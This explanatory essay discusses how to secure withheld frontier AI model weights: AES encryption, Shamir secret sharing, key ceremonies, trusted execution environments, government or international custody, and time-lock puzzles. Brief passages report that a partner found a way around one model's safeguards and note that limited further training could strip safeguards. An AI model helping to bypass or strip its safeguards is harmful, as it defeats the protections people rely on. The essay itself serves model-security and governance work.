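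AES has resisted attack much better. Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened version of AES-128 that was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling, whereas full AES-128 has ten and AES-256 has fourteen. The attack still requires 2^105 pieces of text chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the secret key. A two-terabyte archive contains only about 2^37 pieces of that size, and the thief chose none of them. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately make them messy, whereas public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure that an attacker may be able to exploit. Aumasson is confident that language models will not break the established ciphers. Anthropic is more cautious and warns against assuming that its models' abilities will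 level off.

A developer can avoid most of this risk by not using public-key methods for the archive. Staff can create the AES key on the isolated machine and carry it to the safe by hand. If they have to send it over a network, they could follow the Cryptography Incident Review Group's advice in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) to use the new NIST standards at the highest security level the application can support and combine them with a method based on different mathematics. The developer could also encrypt the archive a second time with an unrelated cipher and a separate key, so that a thief would have to break both.

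Software errors are probably a greater danger than a flaw in AES itself. Mythos Preview found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and MiniMax found that the official code for one scheme truncated its random seed. A similar error in the archive software could leave a nominally 256-bit key with so few possible values that a thief could try them all. The developer should have independent experts check the key-generation program before encrypting the model, because it cannot fix the encryption on a stolen copy.

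## The case for splitting the key among several parties

When the developer runs the vault, anyone who controls the developer controls the model. If several independent parties each hold a share of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to rebuild it, no company, official or thief can open the model alone.

Someone who bought the developer out of bankruptcy, or police who raided its offices, would get only an encrypted file and one share of the key, which is useless on its own. Managers who wanted the model back because a competitor had pulled ahead would first have to convince outsiders. Unlike deletion, splitting the key also leaves the model available for any use that enough of the key holders accept.

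### Encrypting the weights once

Staff encrypt the weights with AES-256 on an isolated machine, as they would for the developer's own vault. Nobody can then read the terabytes of encrypted data without the 32-byte key, so only the key has to be split. Each share is about as short as the key and fits on a smart card or a slip of paper.

A developer could seal a whole family of checkpoints under one master key and split only that key. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each block of weights with its own random key and then encrypts all those keys with a master key. The format was designed for distributing commercial models, but the same structure would work here. The drawback is that if the people holding shares of the master key opened one checkpoint, they would open them all, so a model that researchers may want to study separately needs its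 own master key.

The parties holding shares of the key should also decide who keeps the encrypted file. If only the developer has it, the developer can destroy the model without asking anyone. A second copy at a site the developer does not control prevents this, although it gives thieves another place to steal the file from.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a much better way to split a key than cutting it into pieces. If a 256-bit key were cut into fifths and shared among five people, four of them together would lack only about 51 bits, which a computer trying a trillion keys a second would find in under an hour.

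### How Shamir's secret sharing works

Shamir's scheme relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Small numbers are enough to show how it works. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 16. After 16 the count returns to 0, so 21 becomes 4.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer, who creates the shares, picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, and uses it as the slope of the line *y* = 11 + 5*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. The three shares are the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

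- 11 + 5 = 16, so the first share is (1, 16).
- 11 + 10 = 21, which becomes 4, so the second share is (2, 4).
- 11 + 15 = 26, which becomes 9, so the third share is (3, 9).

The first two shareholders can recover the secret by working out the slope. Between their points, *y* changes by 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 16 − 5 = 11. Between the first and third shareholders' points, *y* changes by 9 − 16 = −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps. The slope is again 5, so they also get 11.

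The first shareholder, working alone, knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 16. The secret could be 11 with a slope of 5, or 3 with a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

For a real key, the dealer replaces 17 with a prime number slightly larger than 2^256. To require three shares instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, the dealer in a *t*-of-*n* scheme uses a curve with *t* − 1 random coefficients and gives out *n* points on it.

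### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold makes theft harder but loss more likely. Suppose that each share, independently of the others, has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen during the pause and a 5 per cent chance of being lost. Under a 3-of-3 rule, thieves need all three shares, so their chance of success is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 per cent. But losing any one share destroys the key, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

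| Rule | Thieves get enough shares | Holders lose too many shares |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Losing the key amounts to deleting the model, which had an expected cost of $250 million in the first example above, while a theft would do $100 billion of harm. With those figures, and assuming the thieves also have the encrypted file, a 3-of-5 rule has an expected cost of about $116 million, nearly all of it from theft. A 4-of-5 rule has an expected cost of about $9 million, even though the holders are far more likely to lose the key. A developer that expects theft to be this harmful should require more than a bare majority of the holders.

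These percentages are too optimistic because real risks are correlated. All the shareholders might use the same brand of smart card, live under the same government or follow the same faulty instructions. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a common cause like these exposes every share at once, the risk of theft under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and raising the threshold to four only lowers it to 1.0 per cent. Past a certain point, the developer gains more from finding shareholders with different equipment in different countries than from adding more shareholders.

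### The election that the cryptographers lost

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for cryptographers, used a 3-of-3 rule in its 2025 election, meaning that all three trustees had to decrypt the result together. Voting lasted a month and was to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. Helios, an online voting system, encrypted the ballots. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his private key, so nobody could recover the result.

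The association's statement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that the rule existed to stop any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes. The IACR was well protected against that kind of dishonesty, but it had no safeguard if a trustee was forgetful.

Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the IACR had decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 rule. According to the news site DIGIT, it also replaced Yung as trustee and introduced written procedures for handling the keys. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that any two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was designed to prevent. Another recommended 3-of-5. Adding one trustee would have been enough, because a 3-of-4 rule still protects against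 two colluders and survives one lost key. In general, to withstand *c* colluders and *l* lost shares, a group needs a threshold of *c* + 1 and a total of *c* + 1 + *l* shareholders.

The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but a developer that lost its key would have to retrain the model. The people holding shares of the developer's key would probably also be less skilled at managing keys than the IACR's trustees. One of Schneier's readers quoted Ben Adida, who created Helios, as saying that managing secret keys was the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

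### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

A much longer-running example comes from the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts with a single root key, managed by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the key to stay inside tamper-resistant devices at secure sites. Three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their credentials before a device can use the key. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to the bodies that run the root. Every smart card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the protection comes from needing three people with their cards in the same room.

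The backups are closer to what a developer would need for a withheld model. IANA encrypts the backup copies of the root key under a second key, which it splits among seven outside representatives so that any five can reconstruct it. No person or organisation may hold the whole second key. Each representative must prove once a year that they still have their share, and if anyone loses track of a backup in transit, IANA must treat the key on it as compromised.

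IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year. Between November 2023 and November 2025, IANA replaced five crypto officers. It also replaced two recovery shareholders in April 2024 and reissued the recovery cards. A pause of several years would bring similar turnover among the holders of a model's key. Anyone can look up the scripts, logs and photographs of past ceremonies through IANA's *DNSSEC Information*, which also covers independent audits.

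The root key is easier to manage than the key to a withheld model for two reasons. First, IANA keeps complete working keys inside its devices, so it can issue new recovery shares even if too many of the old ones are lost, whereas the key to a withheld model might exist only as shares. Second, IANA can replace the root key, as it did on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. A developer cannot change the key on an encrypted file that someone has already copied.

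The people at a root ceremony also all want the internet to keep working, whereas the people holding shares of the key to a dangerous model may disagree about whether anyone should ever open it. IANA's experience is little help in settling that disagreement.

### Creating the key without a dealer

In Shamir's scheme, whoever splits the secret knows it and could keep a copy. Distributed key generation avoids this because the shareholders create the secret together and nobody sees all of it.

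In the earlier example, the three shareholders could each choose a random line, such as 4 + 2*x*, 9 + *x* and 15 + 2*x*. Working modulo 17, each calculates the height of their own line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeps the value for their own position and privately sends the others theirs. The first shareholder then has 6, 10 and 0, which add up to 16. The second has 8, 11 and 2, which add up to 4, and the third has 10, 12 and 4, which add up to 9. These are the same three shares as before. The secret is 4 + 9 + 15 = 28, or 11 modulo 17, but nobody has calculated it. As long as one shareholder chose at random and kept the choice private, the others could not have predicted or fixed the result.

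A machine still has to assemble the full key to encrypt the weights with AES. This adds little risk, because the machine already holds the unencrypted weights, so a thief who controlled it would not need the key. The parties holding shares of the key should be present for the encryption. They could ask the model a few test questions to check that it is the right one, then watch staff encrypt it and shred the machine's storage.

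Public-key encryption avoids assembling the key at this stage. The shareholders create a joint public key that anyone can use to encrypt, but decryption requires the threshold number of shares. A developer could then encrypt each checkpoint it archives during training without being able to decrypt it alone. But this leaves the model vulnerable if weaknesses are found in public-key methods, like those OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that several well-placed people suspect these weaknesses affect a common type of 256-bit elliptic curve.

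The two companies say that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. But shared decryption based on lattices, the mathematics behind the main standards, is less mature. In an abstract posted by the IACR (2025), Cini, Lai and Woo list drawbacks of existing schemes, such as very large decryption shares and security proofs that hold only against weaker attackers. Shamir's scheme does not depend on any unsolved mathematical problem, so for a long pause it is safer to split an AES key directly and carry the shares by hand.

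### Checking and refreshing the shares

A damaged or false share can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If the third shareholder in the example hands over 10 instead of 9, combining it with the first share gives a secret of 2, with no sign of an error. In verifiable secret sharing, the dealer also publishes values that let each shareholder check that their share lies on the same curve as the others. In some versions, a quantum computer could calculate the key from these values. For a long pause, the group should choose a version, such as Torben Pedersen's, that keeps the key hidden from any computer.

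The risk of theft grows during a long pause because a thief can collect shares one at a time. The shareholders can prevent this by refreshing the shares, which changes every share but not the secret. In the example, they add a line that passes through zero, such as 3*x*. The shares become (1, 2), (2, 10) and (3, 1), which still give the secret, 11. A thief who stole the first share before the change and the second share after it would calculate 5. In practice, all the shareholders help generate a random line, so that nobody knows it, and then destroy their old shares.

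If each share has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen each year and nobody notices the thefts, a thief has a 32 per cent chance of collecting three of the five shares over ten years. Refreshing the shares every year reduces that chance to about 1.2 per cent. It also lets the group replace members who retire or lose their shares, as long as enough valid shares remain. Refreshing cannot help once a thief has enough shares from the same period, and the shareholders have to trust one another to destroy the old ones.

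### The moment of decryption

Splitting the key protects the model only while it is encrypted. Once the parties have combined their shares of the key and decrypted the weights to run the model, whoever controls the machine can copy the weights. The parties may have agreed only to a week of safety research, but the key cannot limit what anyone does with the model after it is decrypted.

A trusted execution environment could help to enforce such limits. This is a protected part of a chip that runs code on decrypted data which the machine's operator cannot read. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which program it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a service that holds a key can release it to such an environment, and several shareholders could adapt the procedure:

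1. The protected program creates a temporary pair of public and private keys. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program and contains the public key.
2. Each shareholder checks the statement against a program they have already audited. They should have compiled the program themselves, because the published version may not match its source code.
3. Each shareholder who agrees encrypts their share with the temporary public key and sends it in.
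4. The program rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs only the tests it was written to run. Nobody outside sees the key or the weights.

Splitting the key would suit a developer that doesn't trust even its own staff. For models at RAND's two highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to lock itself out of the weights from the start of training. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it.

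Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several weaknesses in these environments: flaws in the chips, attacks by people with physical access, forged statements and malicious code inserted when the program is built. An attacker might also run an old program that has a known flaw but still has permission to decrypt the weights. The shares in step 3 are sent under public-key encryption, so someone could record them and decrypt them years later unless the encryption resists quantum computers.

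Scale adds to the difficulty because a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's analysis treats the AI chip as a single device and does not cover the connections between chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described shared control through trusted execution environments as hypothetical and called for demonstrations. For now, such an environment is best used as an extra layer of protection inside a guarded, disconnected facility.

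In principle, the parties could run the model without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate jointly on shares of the weights, but both are far too slow. According to Zhu and colleagues, a fully encrypted model with about 100 million weights takes several minutes per pass, which produces roughly one token. If a pass takes three minutes and the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about three weeks per token. Multi-party computation needs less calculation but a lot of communication between the parties, and Zhu and colleagues consider it hard to scale to large models too.

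### DeepMind's proposal to split the model itself

To avoid the overhead of these methods, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) proposed a simpler one, in which each party holds a different part of the weights. One party might hold the first layer of the network and another the rest. They would pass intermediate results back and forth, so the model would run only while both took part.

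A party that wanted full control could try to train a replacement for the missing part. To see how hard this would be, the researchers trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, reset one part of each network to random values and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. In many cases it took about 40 per cent of the original training, and restoring somewhat worse performance often required much less. The number of missing weights made little difference. Game-playing agents were harder to restore, but having records of the original agent's play made the attacker's task much easier.

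Martic and colleagues warned that faster methods of restoring a network probably exist, so 40 per cent is an upper limit for the networks they tested. Those networks were tiny by current standards, so the figure can't be applied directly to a frontier model. Two of the findings are still discouraging, because networks with shortcuts between layers, which modern language models also have, were easier to restore to most of their performance, and a developer that withholds a model may well have kept logs of what the model did.

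For storage, splitting the key is clearly better than splitting the model. One share of a key is useless to a thief, while part of a model could save them more than half the cost of training. Splitting the model might still be useful while it runs, because it would hinder anyone who breaks into only one party's computers.

### Who should hold the shares

No published agreement specifies who should hold the key to a withheld frontier model. The obvious candidates have different reasons for refusing a request to unlock it and for unlocking it when they shouldn't.

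| Shareholder | Why include it | Why it might refuse | How it might collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It knows the model and has most to lose from a leak | A safety study could embarrass it | With a rival, if both want the pause to end |
| Rival developer | It has a strong motive to expose cheating | It gains if a competitor's model stays locked | With the developer, in return for access |
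| Home government | It can guard its share well and punish thieves | It may fear the political consequences of a release | By ordering other domestic shareholders to cooperate |
| Foreign government | It can stop the home government from using the model alone | It can demand concessions for its consent | By bribing or spying on other shareholders |
| Auditor | It has little commercial interest in the model | It may fear liability if something goes wrong | With whoever pays it or threatens it |

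If the developer, the rival and the auditor are all American, the US government could hold one share of the key and force those three to hand over theirs. It would then have four of the five shares, enough to satisfy a 3-of-5 rule or even a 4-of-5 rule. The group should therefore count how many shares each government could obtain.

A better arrangement would split the key among seven holders, for example three in the United States, two in Europe and two in Asia, and let any four open the model. No region could then open it alone or block the others by refusing. Holders in different regions could still collude, but they would have to do it across borders, with more people who might reveal the plan.

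The US government may object that foreigners could open an American company's model without its consent. The group could give the government a veto by encrypting the weights a second time under a key that only the government holds. But if the government lost that key, the model would be lost too, just as the IACR lost its election results. It would be safer to split the second key among several government agencies and set the threshold so that the key still works if one or two of them lose their shares.

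Before they seal the model, the shareholders also need written rules on who may ask to open it, what evidence a request must include and how soon each shareholder must answer. The deadline is needed because never replying has the same effect as refusing. IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. A similar delay would suit most requests to open a withheld model, because it would give the shareholders time to examine the request and make a hasty decision less likely.

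## The case for government or international custody

A government could take custody of a withheld model, or several governments could set up an international body to do so. Unlike a group that shares a key, governments have their own guards, spies and prisons, and they already store things they consider too dangerous for private owners.

National security agencies run classified sites where everyone who enters has passed a background check. They employ counter-intelligence officers to look for bribes and threats that a company's custodians might never report, and their spying may reveal that a foreign service is planning a theft. RAND wrote in 2024 that a developer would probably need these agencies' help to protect weights from the most capable states.

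A government can also set the penalties. Stealing a trade secret is already a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to 15 years in prison if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Passing secret nuclear weapons data to a foreign country can carry a life sentence, and Congress could protect the weights of a dangerous model in the same way.

A developer has too little reason to pay for this kind of security. In the earlier examples, a theft would do $100 billion of harm, nearly all of it to people with no stake in the company, and the company cannot lose more than it is worth. An elected government has to answer to many of the people at risk. It will also probably outlast the company, and no creditor can make it sell the model.

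### Who holds the files and who may run the model

Government custody could take at least four forms.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The government holds the only copy | The government, unless the law forbids it | Everyone depends on one custodian |
| The government holds a duplicate | Both the government and the developer | Thieves have a second target |
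| The government guards the developer's site | The developer | The guards could take the files if ordered to |
| The government holds the key and the developer the encrypted file | Neither without the other | The government could seize the file |

A custody law would have to specify who may run the model as well as who keeps it. Otherwise, an agency with the only copy and enough chips could use the model however it liked. Congress could forbid the agency to decrypt the weights without a court order, or let the developer's researchers work with the model at a government site. The US nuclear weapons laboratories divide responsibility similarly, with the government owning the sites and contractors operating them.

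Giving the government a duplicate of the model is the easiest form of custody to arrange but the least secure. If each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen and a theft would cause $100 billion of harm, a second copy raises the total chance of theft to about 0.2 per cent and the expected harm from $100 million to about $200 million. The government might still want a duplicate if it intended to test the model or feared that the company would destroy it. Guarding the model at the developer's site avoids both a transfer and a second copy. Holding only the decryption key prevents the company from reversing its decision to withhold the model.

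### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has already made a company withdraw its two most advanced models, though it did not take custody of them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

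Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

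The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find. Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026), and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

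The order controlled access to the models but left their weights with Anthropic. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But customers use these models over the internet, so the weights never leave the company's servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* also points out that traditional export controls assume an item moves from one country to another. A model locked in a California vault stays where it is. Commerce might be able to keep a company's foreign staff away from the model, including researchers needed to make it safe, but export law offers no obvious way to make the company hand over the files.

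The order still had wider effects. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration has not released its framework for frontier models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may share models with other governments.

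Conner had made the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before launching it generally. Conner calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If so, officials could probably also obtain a copy of a withheld model's weights by asking for it, and the courts and the public might never find out.

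Chatham House calls the administration's approach volatile. Within a month, the administration disclaimed licensing, shut down two models and allowed them back. A government's policy on a particular model can change faster than a company's, even though the government itself may last for centuries.

### Whether the law allows seizure or compulsory deposit

No federal statute appears to specifically let the government seize a model's weights or require developers to deposit them. More general powers are also limited. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the president to requisition property for national defence, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

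If Congress authorised seizure, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, which would be hard to calculate for a model that cost $500 million to train but that nobody may sell. Developers might also argue that weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

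The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for much more drastic legislation. It made the government the sole owner of fissile material in the United States, and private companies could not own any until 1964.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to compulsory deposit. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to give the Secretary of Energy any materials needed for a testing programme, possibly including the weights. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

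The bill would let developers keep their own copies, so the government would hold a duplicate. It sets no security standard for the copies the department receives. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill makes no provision for what would then happen to the weights.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would leave the weights with the company. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to shut a model down. The company would then have to preserve the weights, even if it thought deleting them was the only safe course. Officials could inspect its site to check that it had obeyed, and violations could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not cover a research prototype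 that no customer has used.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of danger. The order would also bind anyone who bought the developer, which would help if the developer went bankrupt during a pause. It would cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs.

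The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, but the emergency powers do not mention storage. These powers would also be the government's only means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Passing the bill as written could therefore make it harder to seize a model on that ground.

### Hacking tools stolen from the NSA and the CIA

Government agencies have lost dangerous software before. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). How the group got them is still not publicly known. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. North Korean hackers used EternalBlue the following month in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used it in June in the NotPetya attack, which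 did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing files on the hacking tools of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked on such tools, had copied the files the year before. A CIA task force found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The task force could not determine how much Schulte had taken, but thought it might be as much as 34 terabytes, the size of 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. The agency discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks published the files. The task force thought the CIA might still not have known about the theft if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead.

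These cases are strong evidence that weights are not safe just because an intelligence agency holds them. They are weaker evidence against sealed storage, because both agencies were using their tools and many employees needed access. A private company might not have stopped the same thieves either. But a leaked model could do more lasting damage than EternalBlue. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw a month before the tool leaked, but no update can disable a stolen model.

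### The temptation to use the model

A military hacking unit would want a model that a company withholds because it is too good at breaking into computers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the Pentagon objected when Anthropic tried to restrict uses of its models such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sanctions followed, which the digital rights group EFF considers unconstitutional retaliation, and a court temporarily blocked them.

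Even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the gain in security. Suppose that government custody reduces the chance of theft during the pause from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. If a theft would cause $100 billion in losses, that reduction is worth $200 million. A 1 per cent chance that the government would misuse the model and cause $20 billion in harm would cancel the benefit.

Congress could reduce the temptation to use the model by choosing a custodian that has no use for it. It tried this with nuclear weapons in 1946, when it gave custody of them to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Truman turned down a military request for custody in 1948. But in April 1951, during the Korean War, he agreed to transfer nine bomb cores to the Air Force, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. Civilian custody delayed military control, which may be enough for a short pause, but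 it did not last through a war and the growth of the arsenal.

Misuse could also be political. Conner warns that the present system would let an administration secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. Custody of the weights would make this easier, since the government would no longer need the developer's cooperation. A law could require a judge's approval and notice to Congress before anyone decrypted the model. It would work better if someone outside the executive branch also held part of the key, because a president willing to ignore the law still could not decrypt the model alone.

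### The Baruch Plan

An international custodian would keep any one government from using the model alone. The most ambitious precedent is the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on behalf of the United States in June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no country could use its veto to escape it.

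The negotiations failed largely because the two sides disagreed about who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban under which countries would destroy their bombs within three months and settle the details of control later. The Soviets thought Baruch's sequence would preserve the American monopoly while inspectors toured their country. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American approach in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

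A pause would raise the same question of who goes first, since the country with the best models would have the most to hand over. Timing should be easier for models, because two countries could encrypt theirs on the same day, whereas dismantling an atomic industry takes years. Secret copies are a bigger problem for models than for uranium, because a country that hands over its weights may have kept a copy, and proving otherwise is difficult.

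The American report on which Baruch based his plan proposed spreading the international nuclear plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own. Putting a copy of a dangerous model in every major country would have a similar effect, but each copy would give thieves another chance to steal it. Spreading shares of the encryption key among countries would be safer.

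### What MIRI's draft agreement does with existing models

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lighter form of international control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out its rules. This body would mostly monitor chips and training that remained under national control, whereas Baruch's authority would have owned the dangerous facilities.

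The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and limit further training of models that predate the treaty to 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the country concerned would have to give the technical body checkpoints on request, including the final model.

That clause is a form of compulsory deposit, but it would mostly apply to less dangerous models. New models within the limits would be trained with far less computing power than today's frontier models. An older, more dangerous model would come under the clause only if its owner trained it further with more than 10^22 operations. The articles on training do not require anyone to hand over, seal or delete a model that is only being stored.

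The limits on further training would also allow some abuse. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the owner of a trillion-weight model could train it on about 1.7 billion tokens without telling anyone. That is probably more than enough to remove its safeguards.

The draft's rules on chips would do more to contain an old model. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little for a two-terabyte model. But compressing the weights to one byte each would shrink the model to one terabyte, which would fit.

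Scher and colleagues want countries to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. They acknowledge that if such a system already exists, governments will have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. International custody of the weights could be one such measure.

The draft's voting rules would suit a sealed model fairly well. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so if the same rule applied to requests to open a model, either country could keep it sealed. Baruch opposed a veto over punishments because a violator could use it to protect itself. A custody treaty could combine the two approaches by requiring both countries' consent to open a model while letting neither block an investigation into a broken seal.

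Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument for stopping the next model, but a weaker one for taking custody of a dangerous model that already exists, since a handful of officials with the only copy would also hold a great deal of power. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal authority and control by several countries, would matter more for custody than for limits on training.

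### How a rival state would read national custody

If the United States moved a model with exceptional hacking ability to a military site, China could not easily tell storage from a weapons programme. It might prepare for a weapons programme by speeding up its own work or trying to steal the model. Allies could become uneasy too. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the June order, which left the weights where they were, had already signalled to other countries that they should not build their future on American AI.

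Leaving the model with its developer would not remove the suspicion. The June order showed how quickly Washington can act against an American company, and Chinese officials may assume that it could get the weights whenever it wanted. Open government custody at a civilian site could alarm them less than secret cooperation between a company and the armed forces. The government could let foreign inspectors check the seals on the storage media without giving them the key, much as the World Health Organization inspects the smallpox stocks in American and Russian laboratories. They could confirm that nobody had opened that copy, but they could not rule out another one elsewhere.

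## Encryption that opens at a set time or on a set condition

A developer could encrypt a withheld model so that nobody can open it until a set date or until some condition holds. The managers who seal the model choose the rule, and their successors can't relax it when a competitor pulls ahead or an official makes demands. A two-year lock would have outlasted both Anthropic's promise to delete models, which it dropped after sixteen months, and the US government's June order, which the government lifted within three weeks.

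### How a time-lock puzzle works

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody, not even the sender, could read it until a certain time had passed. Their examples included an auction bid, a diary that opens after fifty years, and spare keys that a government could use only after a year's delay.

A short key does not guarantee a delay, because the search for it can be split among computers. If one computer needs ten years to try every possible key, ten computers need only one year. Rivest and his co-authors wanted a calculation that extra computers could not speed up, and they chose repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number *n*, keeps the remainder and squares that. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the steps cannot be shared among computers,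 although a faster computer still finishes sooner.

The number *n* is the product of two secret primes. Suppose they are 23 and 47, so *n* is 1,081, and the puzzle requires ten squarings starting from 2. The remainders after dividing by *n* at each step are 4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64 and 853. If the secret key is 100, the maker publishes 100 + 853 = 953, along with *n*, the starting number and the number of squarings. Anyone who does the ten squarings gets 853 and can subtract it from 953 to recover the key.

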